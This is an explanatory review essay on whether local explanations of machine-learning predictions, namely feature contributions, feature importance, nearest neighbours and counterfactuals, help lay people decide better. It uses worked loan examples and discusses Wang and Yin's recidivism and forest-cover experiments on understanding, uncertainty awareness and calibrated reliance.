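# Do local explanations of AI predictions help non-experts make decisions?

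## Four kinds of local explanation, and what it means for one to help

In an AI-assisted decision, a person looks at a case, sees what a machine-learning model predicts about it, and makes the final choice. For example, a bank clerk might see a model's estimate of the risk that a borrower will default, or a judge might see a score for the chance that a defendant will reoffend. In experiments, participants usually give their own answer first, then see the model's prediction and may change their answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found some version of this procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed.

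If a clerk thinks a borrower will repay and the model predicts default, the prediction alone gives her little help in working out whether she or the model has missed something. Designers try to help by adding a local explanation, which explains why the model gave its output for one particular case. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all cases, but Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) point out in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that a model that is explainable as a whole may still make individual decisions that are hard to explain.

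In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues note that experiments have found no consistent benefit from explanations, and that explanations can make people more likely to follow the AI when it is wrong. They describe people as weighing the AI's output against their own intuition, which may come from knowledge of the subject, experience with the task or pattern recognition. It is hard to say whether local explanations improve decisions, partly because the word "explanation" covers displays with very different contents. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared four common kinds: feature importance, feature contribution, nearest neighbours and counterfactuals. A single small model is enough to show how they differ.

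### One loan application, explained four ways

Take an invented model that predicts default from two features, the number of payments an applicant has missed and the applicant's income in thousands. It computes a score

$$z = 0.2 + 0.6 \times \text{missed payments} - 0.05 \times \text{income}$$

and turns the score into a probability of default, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A score above zero means a probability above one half, and the model then predicts default. The applicant on the clerk's screen has missed 3 payments and earns 30, so $z = 0.5$ and the probability is 0.62. The average applicant has missed 1 payment and earns 40, which gives $z = -1.2$ and a probability of 0.23.

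A feature-contribution explanation divides the 1.7-point gap between these two people's scores among the features, giving each a signed share. Missed payments contribute $0.6 \times (3 - 1) = +1.2$, and income contributes $-0.05 \times (30 - 40) = +0.5$. The clerk typically sees these shares as two bars pointing towards "default". For an applicant who earned 60, the income bar would be −1.0 and point the other way.

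The arithmetic is this easy only because the score is a weighted sum. On the probability scale, the answer depends on which feature one changes first. Start from the average applicant at 0.23. Raising missed payments to 3 adds 0.27, and cutting income to 30 then adds another 0.12. In the opposite order, income adds 0.10 and missed payments add 0.29. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, takes the average over all orders. Missed payments get 0.28 and income gets 0.11, and the two again sum to the whole gap, now 0.39. In general, if $F$ is the set of all features and $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known, feature $i$ receives

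$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where the fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases the popular method SHAP on this formula. Most models cannot take a case with a feature missing, so SHAP defines $f(S)$ as the model's expected output given the features in $S$. The paper shows that, among explanations that simply add up feature by feature, only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions: the shares sum to the model's output, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature whose effect grows in a revised model never gets a smaller share. LIME, another widely used method, produces similar-looking scores but calculates them differently. As *Algorithms to estimate Shapley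 value feature attributions* (2022) describes it, LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around one case and, when that simple model is linear, uses its coefficients as scores.

For a linear model whose features are independent of one another, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is the loan calculation above. But real borrowers with low incomes probably miss more payments, and when two features are correlated like this, their SHAP values depend on how the software handles the correlation. Either way, the clerk sees a separate bar for each feature, with no sign that the two are correlated.

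Contributions also don't show what would have changed the outcome. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give the example of a credit denial in which annual income and loan amount have the largest weights. The applicant still does not know whether changing one of them would be enough, or both, or whether even changing both would fall short. Changing a feature with a large contribution may also leave the prediction the same. Suppose another applicant has missed 5 payments and earns 20. The score is 2.2, and income contributes +1.0, twice as much as in the original case. Raising this applicant's income to the average of 40 lowers the score only to 1.2, and the model still predicts default.

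A feature-importance explanation carries less information than this. It ranks features by how much they matter to the model and omits the sign. Suppose applicants typically differ from the average by 1 missed payment and 10 thousand of income. Missed payments then typically move the score by 0.6 and income by 0.5, so missed payments rank first. People often compute such rankings for the whole model, in which case every borrower gets the same two bars, including the one earning 60 whose income lowered the risk. Such an explanation is local only in the loose sense that it appears next to an individual prediction. Importance can also be computed for a single case. InterpretML's *Estimating local and global feature importance scores using DiCE*, a guide to a software tool, scores a feature by how often it has to change to alter the output for one input, then combines those scores into one for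 the whole model. Even the single-case version omits direction, so a clerk who learns that income mattered has to guess whether it helped or hurt.

A nearest-neighbour explanation shows past cases in place of numbers about features. The software measures the distance $d$ between the present case $x$ and each stored case, and displays the closest. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Users*, write this as $\arg\min_{x_s \in X} d(x_s, x)$, where $X$ is the set of available cases. If the bank treats one missed payment as equivalent to 10 thousand of income, the clerk might see these three invented borrowers:

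| Past borrower | Missed payments | Income (thousands) | Distance | Model's probability of default | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 32 | 0.2 | 0.60 | Defaulted |
| B | 3 | 27 | 0.3 | 0.66 | Defaulted |
| C | 3 | 35 | 0.5 | 0.56 | Repaid |

The clerk learns from the last column that cases like this one go both ways and that the model would have been wrong about borrower C. Contributions and rankings cannot tell her this. Designers do not always show that column. If a display listed the model's predictions for the neighbours without their outcomes, it would read "default" three times, and the clerk would not see this reason to doubt the model.

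Neighbours don't show the model's reasoning. Jin and colleagues define similarity by features alone, regardless of the predictions, so a model with quite different weights would retrieve the same three borrowers. The choice of distance measure also matters, because a bank that gave income more weight when measuring similarity could retrieve different people. Three past cases are also a tiny sample from which to estimate anything. Lay participants in Jin and colleagues' study found using similar examples close to how people already make decisions, but they wanted to compare the cases side by side, feature by feature. This suggests that a list of neighbours leaves much of the analysis to the reader.

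A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the case that would have changed the prediction. With 2 missed payments in place of 3, the loan score falls to −0.1, the probability falls to 0.48, and the model predicts repayment. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set out the general recipe. Given the real case $x$ and a desired output $y'$, one looks for an altered case $x'$ that solves

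$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x').$$

The squared term pushes the prediction for $x'$ towards the target, and the distance term keeps $x'$ close to the real person. In practice the software solves for $x'$ repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ each time, until the prediction is near enough to $y'$. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k},$$

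where $\text{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how widely feature $k$ typically varies. This choice favours answers that change few features, which makes them easier to read.

It also determines which answer the clerk gets. Raising income from 30 to 41 thousand would flip the loan prediction too, so a sentence about income would be just as true of the model as one about missed payments. If the typical spreads are 1 missed payment and 10 thousand of income, removing a missed payment is a distance of 1.0 and the income change is a distance of 1.1, so the screen shows the sentence about missed payments. If the spread of incomes were 12 thousand, the income change would be a distance of only 0.92, and the clerk would read about income instead.

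Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of distance can cause problems. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race (coded as 0 for white and 1 for black), earlier grades and an entrance exam, using data known to produce bias against black students. With a plain squared distance, the nearest counterfactual for one black student kept the exam score almost unchanged, raised the earlier grade average from 3.3 to 3.5, and set race to −0.3. After they rescaled the distance and forced race to be 0 or 1, the counterfactual was easier to read and more disturbing. The network would have predicted an average grade if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and been white. They add that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual captures only some of the dependencies between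 the features and the decision.

Wachter and colleagues' method also uses no causal model, so it varies each feature as if the others would stay the same. This is a limitation for the borrower, and he cannot act on the advice to have missed one fewer payment. But they wrote mainly for people affected by a decision, who want to understand it, contest it or do better next time. The clerk needs to know whether to believe the model. For her, the useful part of the counterfactual may be how small the change is. One missed payment separates this borrower from the opposite prediction, so the case is close.

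### What counts as help

A clerk could read all four displays correctly and still not know whether this borrower will default. The displays describe the model or the data behind it, and only the outcomes of similar past borrowers give her direct evidence about borrowers. So whether an explanation helps depends on what we expect it to achieve.

The most obvious way an explanation could help is by making final decisions more accurate, so that the clerk approves more loans that end in repayment and refuses more that would end in default. It could also help her calibrate her trust, relying on the AI more where it is likely to be right and less where it is likely to be wrong. Third, it could improve her understanding of the model, which researchers test by asking factual questions about it or by forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output for a case. Wang and Yin judged explanations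 by whether they improved understanding, made people aware of the model's uncertainty, and helped them calibrate their trust. Their later and longer study, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022), kept these three standards, which do not include decision accuracy. Awareness of uncertainty belongs with calibrated trust because it is one way to achieve it. If the loan model's probabilities are accurate, about 38 of every 100 borrowers with a score like this one's will repay, and a clerk who has her own reasons to expect repayment should overrule the model far more readily here than at a probability of 0.95.

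In practice, an explanation can meet one of these goals and miss another. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared evaluations based on real decisions with those based on proxy tasks, such as predicting the AI's output. They found that results on the proxy tasks did not predict results on the real decisions, and that what participants said about the systems did not predict how well participants performed. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people judge eight loan applications each and found a similar mismatch. Participants rated counterfactual explanations as less understandable, but when the AI was right, they relied on it more with counterfactuals. Cau and Spano write in the abstract that counterfactuals improved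 overall accuracy, but in their list of contributions they write only that counterfactuals potentially improved it.

Raees and Papangelis treat trust as an attitude, which questionnaires can record, and reliance as behaviour, which can be observed case by case. A person may report high trust in a system because it tends to agree with her, or follow a system she distrusts because she has no alternative. Reliance is what matters for decisions, and it can go wrong in two ways. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right.

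Average accuracy can hide both. For example, a clerk might decide 100 yes-or-no cases with a model that is right in 70 of them. The counts below are invented.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (70 cases): clerk follows it | 50 | 60 |
| AI right (70 cases): clerk rejects it (under-reliance) | 20 | 10 |
| AI wrong (30 cases): clerk rejects it | 15 | 5 |
| AI wrong (30 cases): clerk follows it (over-reliance) | 15 | 25 |
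| Correct final decisions out of 100 | 65 | 65 |

The explanation changed the clerk's behaviour a great deal, though a study that reported only the bottom row would show no effect. She now follows the AI in 85 cases, up from 65. She gains ten good decisions from less under-reliance and loses ten to more over-reliance. Her trust is also worse calibrated. Without the explanation she followed right advice 71% of the time and wrong advice 50% of the time. With it, she follows right advice 86% of the time and wrong advice 83% of the time, so she hardly distinguishes between them. In both conditions she does worse than the model alone.

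The same change in behaviour can look like a success if the model is better. If the clerk's rates of following right and wrong advice, with and without the explanation, are as before but the model is right in 90 cases out of 100, the explanation raises her accuracy from about 69% to about 79%, even though it makes her much worse at telling good advice from bad. An explanation that merely persuades people to follow the AI will raise accuracy whenever the AI outperforms them by enough, so accuracy gains reported without a breakdown by whether the advice was right deserve some suspicion. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 16 reported decision accuracy, 13 reported over-reliance and 8 reported under-reliance, even though the review covered only studies that had set out to measure appropriate reliance.

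Even that breakdown mixes people who learned from the advice with people who would have got the answer anyway. If the clerk had already decided on "default" before the model agreed with her, her correct decision is little evidence of how she used the model. An alternative approach, which Raees and Papangelis trace to Schemmer and colleagues, therefore uses only cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people who started out right keep their answer despite wrong advice. Both measures require an answer recorded before the advice appears, which is a large part of why the two-step procedure has become standard. I think this makes the procedure less realistic, since many clerks would see the model's score before forming any view.

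Offsetting effects of this kind appear in real data. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people took more good advice when explanations included examples than when they were purely feature-based, which raised relative AI reliance by between 0.3% and 32.9% (a 99% confidence interval). Explanations with examples also made people less resistant to bad advice than people who saw no explanation, which lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% (a 95% interval). The intervals are very wide, and the gain and the loss come from different comparisons, so subtracting one from the other would not give a net effect.

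*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations modestly raised appropriate reliance overall, by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave one fused recommendation and by 3.8 points when it broke its advice into parts. But participants who received wrong advice corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of explanations on whether participants followed the advice also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper cautions against reading the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. This is the same pattern as the clerk with the better model, on a much smaller scale.

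### What the person already knows

To reject wrong advice for a good reason, the clerk needs grounds for doubting it, and those depend on what she knows. They may come from domain knowledge, which is knowledge of the task itself. An experienced lender may know that people in seasonal trades miss payments every winter and catch up in spring. When she sees that missed payments contributed +1.2, she can ask whether this applicant is one of them. The 32 lay participants in Jin and colleagues' study described using feature attributions in roughly this way, by comparing the features the AI had picked out with what they already knew. Someone who knows nothing about lending can read the same bar but has no basis for objecting to it.

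Knowledge of AI is separate from knowledge of the task. It includes knowing that a contribution is measured relative to an average case, that a probability of 0.62 leaves a large chance of error, and that a counterfactual describes the model and may be poor advice in real life. A data scientist could know all of this and have no idea why borrowers default. In their initial survey, Wang and Yin asked participants separate questions about familiarity with the task, technical literacy and literacy about algorithms.

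This kind of familiarity is self-reported and may differ from how well people do the task. It is usually called perceived expertise, and much of the evidence relies on it. Raees and Papangelis observe that studies mostly measure expertise through fixed self-reports. They also find that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and that many (45%) set tasks unrelated to what the participants knew.

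*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues in which explanations led people who reported more familiarity with a task into automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's output. Perhaps real experience made those people too comfortable with advice that looked reasonable, or perhaps they had overrated themselves and lacked the skill to catch the errors. We cannot tell from self-reports alone which is right, and the two possibilities have different implications for whether teaching people about a task would make explanations more useful to them.

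The word "non-expert" is also ambiguous, since it can describe a person who lacks training in AI, knowledge of the task, or both. Wang and Yin's participants judged either whether a defendant would reoffend or whether spruce and fir dominated a patch of forest. Most people have some opinion about why offenders reoffend, but few have one about which trees grow on a given slope. Having an opinion is enough to raise perceived expertise, even if the opinion is wrong.

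## The experiments that compared all four methods on a familiar and an unfamiliar task

By 2021, experiments had tested different kinds of explanation on different tasks, so it was hard to tell whether their mixed results came from the explanations or the tasks. Wang and Yin, both at Purdue University, also noticed that few experiments had checked some of the things people want explanations to do. They therefore tested all four kinds of explanation with the same procedure on two tasks, one that most people feel they know something about and one that most people don't.

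Feature contributions did well on the familiar task. On the unfamiliar task, many of the explanations met none of Wang and Yin's three criteria. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* reports a later experiment in which feature contributions still did well on a familiar task when the model was more complex. I think it is plausible that local explanations are useful mainly to people who already know something about the task. This interpretation is less certain than the results themselves, because the two tasks differ in many ways besides familiarity.

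### What the participants did

In the recidivism experiment, 782 participants judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the forest experiment, 561 participants judged whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. Wang and Yin had first run a pilot study, in which 83% of participants said they knew more about recidivism than about forests.

Participants completed an entry survey and a tutorial, then worked through 32 cases. In a case about reoffending, for example, they read a defendant's profile, predicted whether the defendant would reoffend, saw the model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. The control group saw only the model's prediction before answering again, while participants in the other four groups also saw one of the four kinds of explanation. After the last case, participants completed an exit survey about the model.

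Wang and Yin assigned people to these five groups at random, so within one experiment the groups should differ only by chance in traits such as how much they know about crime or how carefully they read. If the group with feature contributions does better than the control group, the contributions are very probably the cause. Differences between the two experiments are harder to explain, because random assignment doesn't make predicting recidivism similar to predicting trees.

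The control group also saw the model's predictions, so the experiments measure what an explanation adds to a prediction. This is the right comparison for a designer who already has a model and is deciding whether to add explanations. But without a control group that saw random explanations, the experiments can't separate the effect of the information in an explanation from the effect of seeing something that looks like one.

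### Three tests and how to pass them

Wang and Yin first tested whether an explanation improved people's understanding of the model. The exit survey had objective questions, which had right and wrong answers, and subjective ones, in which participants rated their own understanding. Both are useful because a tidy bar chart can make people feel they understand a model they could not describe.

Objective questions favor some methods over others, though. A question about which feature counts most is easier for someone who has seen a ranking on 32 screens than for someone who has seen 32 counterfactuals, each naming only a feature or two. Counterfactuals help more when the question is whether a particular change would flip a prediction. So a method may pass this test partly because its format matches the questions.

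The second test was whether people recognised the model's uncertainty, so the 32 cases included both high-confidence and low-confidence predictions. Suppose a model is right in 90% of its high-confidence predictions and 60% of its low-confidence ones. A participant who follows it 80% of the time in both groups has missed the difference, while one who follows it 90% of the time when it is confident and 60% of the time when it isn't has noticed some difference, even if she can't describe it.

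An explanation can help here only if it gives some clue to the model's confidence in a prediction. Mixed results among similar cases suggest that confidence is low, as does a counterfactual showing that a very small change to the input would change the prediction. A ranking of features for the whole model gives no such clue.

Feature contributions are trickier to read. In the loan example, both bars pointed towards default though the probability was only 0.62, because the bars start from the average applicant and most of their combined length only reached the borderline. A reader who doesn't know the starting point can easily take two bars on the same side as a sign of certainty. If the display shows the starting point, she can add up the bars and see how close the case is to the borderline, though I doubt many people do this for all 32 cases.

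The third test was calibrated trust. Wang and Yin divided trust into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust, which correspond roughly to relying on the AI when one should, over-reliance and under-reliance. Their "trust" is closer to what others call reliance, because it concerns what people did with the predictions.

Suppose the model is right in 24 of the 32 cases. A participant follows it in 20 of those and rejects it in 4, and among the 8 cases where it is wrong she follows it in 5 and rejects it in 3. The counts are invented, but they show how the categories work:

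| | Model right (24 cases) | Model wrong (8 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer agrees with the model | 20 (appropriate trust) | 5 (overtrust) |
| Final answer differs from the model | 4 (undertrust) | 3 (appropriate trust) |

Her trust was appropriate in 23 of the 32 cases. Her final answer was correct in exactly those 23 cases, because rejecting a wrong prediction on a yes-or-no question means choosing the right answer. Wang and Yin's standards don't include decision accuracy, but scoring trust case by case in this way would measure it anyway.

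Like accuracy, the scoring can therefore reward a participant for copying the model. If this participant had copied it every time, her trust would have been appropriate in 24 cases, compared with 23 when she made her own decisions. The count of overtrust would reveal the copying, and so would the test of uncertainty, because a person who always copies the model follows it just as often when its confidence is low. This is a good reason to use several tests and to give more credit to a method that passes more than one.

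### What they found

On the recidivism task, feature contributions satisfied more of the three standards than the other methods did, though not all of them. Counterfactuals did not improve calibrated trust. On the forest task, many of the explanations, though perhaps not all, satisfied none of the standards, so one of the four chosen at random would probably have done no detectable good.

Feature contributions have an obvious advantage over a ranking, because their signs let a participant check whether the defendant's age and record moved the model's prediction in the direction she thinks they should. Over 32 cases, she can also learn how the model generally uses the features, which would help her answer the questions at the end.

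The result for counterfactuals is more surprising, because they are appealing in theory: they contrast the decision with an alternative, which is often what people want when they ask why something happened. But a display might tell a participant that the model would have predicted no reoffence if the defendant had had two previous arrests instead of three. She could take this as a reason to believe the prediction, because previous arrests are a sensible thing for a model to use, or as a reason to doubt it, because a single arrest changes the prediction. If some participants read it one way and some the other, the average effect on calibration could be close to zero. This mechanism is a guess, and Cau and Spano's loan experiment points to a more favourable view, since people who saw counterfactuals relied more on the AI when it was right. However, calibration also requires people not to follow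 the AI when it is wrong.

The same display is also harder to interpret in the forest task. Suppose it shows that the model would have changed its prediction if the area had been 150 metres lower. To judge whether the case was close, participants need to know whether 150 metres is a lot. Most people have a rough sense of scale for arrest records but not for spruce habitat, so they can't interpret this clue to the model's uncertainty, though a forester easily could. Domain knowledge can thus affect how well people understand an explanation, as well as giving them grounds for disagreeing with it.

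It is less obvious why so many explanations failed to improve understanding of the model on the unfamiliar forest task. Someone who knows nothing about trees can still learn that the model associates height with spruce. She has more to learn than a participant in the recidivism task, who could guess without any explanation that more previous arrests raise the predicted risk. If explanations worked only by supplying missing information, one might expect larger gains in understanding on the forest task. The failures there suggest that people don't retain the information, or can't do much with it, when they have nothing to connect it to.

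Evidence from another group fits this. In pilot sessions for *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), participants talked through the factors behind each prediction and tended to disagree with the AI when its explanation contradicted their intuitions. People who have no intuitions about a task lack this reason to question the AI.

### How much weight the pattern can bear

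A method that fails a test may still have a real effect, one too small for the experiment to detect. The forest experiment was smaller, so it was more likely to miss things. If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 156 people in the recidivism experiment and about 112 in the forest experiment. The uncertainty in the difference between an explanation group and the control group, measured in standard deviations of whatever score one is comparing, is then about

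$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{156}} \approx 0.11 \quad\text{for recidivism, and}\quad \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{112}} \approx 0.13 \quad\text{for forests.}$$

If an explanation improved scores by a third of a standard deviation on both tasks, the recidivism experiment would detect the improvement about 84% of the time and the forest experiment about 70% of the time, using the usual 5% threshold. This makes improvements noticeably easier to miss on the unfamiliar task, but it would not by itself make many methods fail every test unless the real effects were small.

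An explanation can pass the threshold on one task and miss it on the other even if its effects on the two tasks are the same. For example, suppose that it improves scores by 0.25 standard deviations in the recidivism experiment and by 0.15 in the forest experiment. Only the first result clears the threshold, but the difference between the two effects is just 0.10, with an uncertainty of about 0.18. The effects could be equal, or the explanation could even work better in the forest experiment. Showing at this threshold that the effect depends on the task would require a gap of about 0.34 standard deviations.

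Wang and Yin describe the effectiveness of explanations as "largely different" on the two tasks. For any single method, the strength of this claim depends on the size of the difference, which a table of passes and failures doesn't show well. The overall pattern is more convincing, because failures across many methods and all three tests are harder to attribute to chance in one comparison.

A method can also pass a test by luck. Four methods and three tests give twelve chances per task. If no explanation had any effect and each test had a 5% chance of a false pass, at least one method would pass something 46% of the time, so a lone pass on the forest task would mean little. Passing two or more of the three tests by luck is much less likely. The probability is about 0.7% for a particular method and about 3% for any of the four. These figures assume the tests are independent, which they aren't,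 because the same people took all three. The real probabilities of a double pass by luck are therefore probably higher, and higher still if each test involves several measures. Even so, passing several tests is stronger evidence for a method than passing one.

### The third experiment, with a more complex model

The best reason to believe the result for feature contributions is that it was replicated. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, by the same researchers, reports three randomised experiments covering two kinds of task and two models of different complexity. On tasks people knew more about, feature contributions satisfied more of the standards, even when the model was inherently complex.

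There was good reason to expect otherwise. In a simple weighted sum, each feature has the same weight for everybody. A participant who sees a large bar for previous arrests in one case can expect a similar bar for the next defendant with a similar record, and after 32 cases she may have a decent picture of the whole model. In a complex model, the effect of one feature can depend on the others. For example, a model might add 0.4 to the score for each previous arrest if the defendant is under 25, but only 0.1 if the defendant is over 40. If the average defendant has one previous arrest, a record of three gives a 22-year-old a bar of about +0.8 and a 50-year-old a bar of about +0.2. Both bars are correct for their own cases, but a participant who learned from the first how much arrests matter would be wrong about the second.

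Local explanations of complex models are therefore harder to generalise from, and it counts somewhat in favour of feature contributions that they remained effective. Perhaps participants mostly judged each case by itself, checking the bars against what they already believed about that kind of defendant. That would work about equally well for either model. The method would then have succeeded less by teaching people how the model works than by giving them something to compare with their own opinion.

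The experiments are less informative about unfamiliar tasks. Each of the three experiments tested one combination of task (familiar or unfamiliar) and model (simple or complex), so at least one of the four combinations went untested. Since the result about complexity concerns the familiar task, the missing combination is apparently a complex model on an unfamiliar task. Explanations would probably work no better there than with a simple model, since many failed even in that easier setting, but this is an extrapolation.

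The third experiment repeats the finding for recidivism with a different model, which makes it less likely that the finding was a fluke or specific to simple models. But the comparison between familiar and unfamiliar tasks is still based on only one task of each kind.

### Whether expertise explains the difference

*Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* carefully describes the tasks as ones where people "perceive themselves" as having different levels of domain expertise. In the pilot, 83% of people said they knew more about recidivism than about forests, but they may still have known very little about either.

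Lay people seem to have real but modest skill at predicting recidivism, and it depends on the conditions. As Yale Scientific reported, Lin and colleagues repeated a 2018 experiment by Dressel and Farid in which ordinary people read short profiles of defendants and predicted whether they would reoffend. With feedback after every answer, Lin's participants were right 64% of the time, against 62% in the original. COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, was right 65% of the time in both. So on those profiles, people's sense that they know something about reoffending has some basis, or at least as much as the algorithm's score does. But when Lin and colleagues took away the feedback, gave people more detailed profiles or moved to other datasets, the algorithms predicted better than people did.

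Familiarity is also relative. In the pilot sessions for *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, people worked on predicting recidivism and on guessing someone's profession from a short biography. They were more confident with the biographies because they found that task easier to relate to and understood the AI's explanations of it better. They looked for highlighted words that would distinguish similar professions. Recidivism was therefore the less familiar task in these sessions, although it was the familiar one when Wang and Yin compared it with the forest task. The sessions were long interviews with a few people, so they provide little evidence about the size of the difference. But they suggest that Wang and Yin compared a moderately familiar task with a very unfamiliar one, and that explanations might help even more on a task people know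 well.

The most serious difficulty is that recidivism and forest cover differ in other ways that could produce the same pattern. One is how accurate people are compared with the model. Suppose that in the recidivism task participants are right 63% of the time on their own, the model is right 65% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree in 46% of cases, and the model is right in just over half of those. A person who could always tell which answer was right whenever the two disagreed would be right in 87% of all cases. The highest achievable accuracy is lower in practice, because people and models use the same information and tend to make the same mistakes, but explanations clearly have room to improve decisions.

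Suppose that participants in the forest task can only guess and that the model is again right 65% of the time. They disagree with it in half the cases, and it is right in 65% of those disagreements. Since their first answers contain no information, their best strategy without some other clue is to follow the model every time, which makes them right 65% of the time. An explanation can hardly help them sort good advice from bad, because they have no knowledge of their own to check it against. It might show them when the model's prediction is uncertain, but on a yes-or-no task even an uncertain prediction is more likely to be right than a guess. So even if the model were equally accurate on both tasks, calibrated trust would be much harder to improve on forests.

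The difficulty is partly the expertise effect under another name, but a person can lack skill at a task without lacking knowledge of its domain. A trained forester might have trouble predicting tree cover from the features on the screen and still understand the explanations. Explanations would help her if what matters is understanding them, but not if what matters is the low ceiling. Because the participants lacked both skill and knowledge, we can't determine from their results which one matters.

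The tasks also differ in moral weight. Predicting that a defendant will reoffend feels like an accusation, so some people may demand more evidence for it than for the opposite answer. They have no such reason to hesitate before predicting spruce. Suppose a participant thinks that each defendant in a certain group has a 60% chance of reoffending, and the model's estimate is the same, so it predicts that they will. She answers "no" for all of them because she is reluctant to condemn anyone at 60%. In a hundred such cases, the model would be right in about sixty, and those would count as undertrust even though she and the model estimated the same risk.

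Green and Chen (2020) make a related distinction between predicting risk and deciding what to do about it. Accuracy can be the only goal of a prediction, but policy decisions are ultimately normative, even when an algorithm informs them. Wang and Yin asked their participants only for predictions, which makes answers easy to score but leaves out part of a judge's work. For example, a judge may understand the model fully and trust it appropriately, yet still release a defendant with a high predicted risk.

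The features also differ between the two tasks. People can imagine how an arrest record leads to another arrest, and they can fit each bar in a feature-contribution display into that explanation. Forest cover depends on land and climate, and a display about it may show mostly physical measurements. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* acknowledges that even for recidivism the numerical values make little sense on their own, so its interface let people change a profile and see how the prediction changed. Perhaps explanations fail on forests because people can't interpret raw measurements, and would do better if the same information came in ordinary words. A designer could then fix the problem by changing the presentation, without having to teach people about forests.

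The experiments used only one familiar task, on recidivism, and one unfamiliar task, on forests. They therefore cannot separate the effect of familiarity from the effects of other differences between the tasks, such as their moral weight or the kinds of features involved. Adding participants to the 1,343 in the first two rounds would not solve this, because the two tasks would still differ in the same ways. With ten familiar tasks and ten unfamiliar ones, those differences might average out.

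One could use the answers about task familiarity in Wang and Yin's entry survey to compare, within the recidivism experiment alone, how explanations affected people who felt more and less familiar with the subject. If explanations helped the more familiar group more, differences between the two tasks could not be the reason. But familiarity was not assigned at random, and people who call themselves familiar with recidivism may also be more educated, more confident or more interested in the study. This comparison would therefore have different confounders from the comparison between tasks, although it would be reassuring if the two agreed.

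None of the participants took part as a professional, so the experiments compare lay people who have some ideas about a subject with lay people who have almost none. This comparison doesn't establish that judges, who know more, would gain even more from feature contributions. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) warns that results from such laboratory experiments may not carry over to high-stakes settings, because their participants usually come from crowdsourcing platforms and are not representative of experts. Judges have their own methods, answer for their decisions and see what happens to some of the people they release. Any of these differences could make an explanation more or less useful to them.

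In the summary of their conference talk, Wang and Yin call for researchers to report the context of their results, and they ask whether designers should pick the right type of explanation for each purpose. I think the experiments support this part of their argument best, because it doesn't depend on why the two tasks gave different results. A company that has found that feature contributions improve trust on a familiar task should not assume they will do the same on an unfamiliar one. There is also good evidence that feature contributions helped lay people who judged recidivism, compared with lay people who saw the same kind of prediction without an explanation.

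To show that knowledge makes the difference, an experiment has to vary what people know while keeping the task as similar as possible. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) kept the form of the task constant by using handwritten digits in a familiar and an unfamiliar script. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) compared people with and without the relevant knowledge on the same images of butterflies and chest X-rays.

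## Other randomised comparisons on decisions made by lay people

Wang and Yin's three standards don't cover whether the clerk's own decisions get better, which is the outcome that matters most to her. Several other experiments with lay people measured this. When the case was a table of facts about a person, such as a defendant's record or a worker's job, adding an explanation to a prediction rarely made decisions more accurate. Explanations helped more when the case was a photograph. The kind of explanation that worked best also varied between experiments, partly because participants had to do different things with the explanations.

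### Feature contributions against a plain statement of confidence

The simplest alternative to an explanation is to tell people how confident the model is. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested both in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to judge whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Each case was a table of eight facts, such as age, occupation and marital status. For each fact, the table also showed how many people out of ten with that attribute earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases with feedback, participants worked through 40 more. In each, they answered, saw some information from the model, and then chose between their own answer and the model's. They earned 5 cents for a correct choice and lost 2 cents for a wrong one.

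The first experiment randomly assigned 72 people to eight conditions. In half of the conditions, participants saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. Those without this information adopted the model's answer about equally often whether its confidence was near chance or near 100%. Those who had it adopted the model's answer much more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemingly a little less often when it was below 60%. A difference this large between the two patterns would very rarely arise by chance (p < 0.001).

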